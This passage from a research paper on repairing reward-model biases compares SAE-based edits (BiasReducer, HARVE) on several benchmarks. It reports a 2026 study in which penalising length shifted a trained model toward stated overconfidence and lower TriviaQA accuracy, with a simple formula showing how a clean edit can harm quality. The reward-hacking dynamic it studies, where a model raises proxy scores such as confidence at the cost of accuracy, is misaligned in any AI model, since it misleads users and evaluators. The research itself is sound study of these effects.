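An edit can work even when the explanation behind it is poor. Without attribute measurements, BiasReducer's features barely tracked the attributes they were named after in ordinary answers, yet the method kept 86% of its gain on RM-Bench-Hard and 76% on Arena-StyleConflict. The features still moved in the right direction when a rewriter changed the attribute, so their names were not entirely wrong. The ordinary SAE, which had no attribute training, still kept 60% and 41% of the full method's gains on the two benchmarks. On RM-Bench-Hard,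 it improved one reward model, GRM-3B, by 8.5 points, compared with 5.2 for the full method.

A likely reason is that length, confidence and heavy formatting tend to occur together in answers. An edit labelled "confidence" may mostly reduce the reward for formatting, which helps on any benchmark where the more polished answer is worse. The label matters more when the test isolates one bias. On JudgeBiasBench, the version without attribute measurements kept only 40% of the gain, and the ordinary SAE kept 16%. *HARVE* depends even less on explaining what it edits, because its directions only record how the hidden states differed when the model made a mistake.

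A successful edit is therefore weak evidence for the explanation that inspired it, and even a correct explanation doesn't guarantee a good repair. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.2 3B with a reward model and subtracted a length penalty from the reward. The average answer length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty caused neither the rise in confidence nor the drop in accuracy.

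They conclude that the penalty redirected training towards confidence, another feature that the reward model scores highly. Accuracy might also have fallen because shorter answers left less room for reasoning. In either case, the penalty shortened answers as intended but made the model less accurate.

A simple model from the same paper shows how even a perfectly clean edit can do harm. Suppose the reward is length plus confidence plus quality, only quality matters, and the edit removes length exactly. Compared with training on the unedited reward, average quality then changes by

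−ρ/β

where ρ is the correlation between length and quality in the answers the language model writes before training, and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from that model. If ρ is 0.5 and β is 2, quality ends up 0.25 standard deviations lower, because the bonus for length had also been pulling quality up. If ρ is −0.5, quality ends up higher by the same amount. Confidence follows the same formula, with its own correlation with length. If shorter answers contain fewer hedges, that correlation is negative and removing the length bonus raises confidence.

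A benchmark of fixed answers doesn't reveal these correlations, since they depend on the language model that will be trained. Lamparth and colleagues prove that a successful edit and a harmful one can get identical scores on every such benchmark, even one that includes the true quality of each answer. They recommend using the edited reward to train a model or select its answers, then measuring quality along with length, confidence and sycophancy. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with all the evidence needed. BiasReducer's training test comes close, but the published training results omit Claude Sonnet 5's check of the answers for unsupported confidence.
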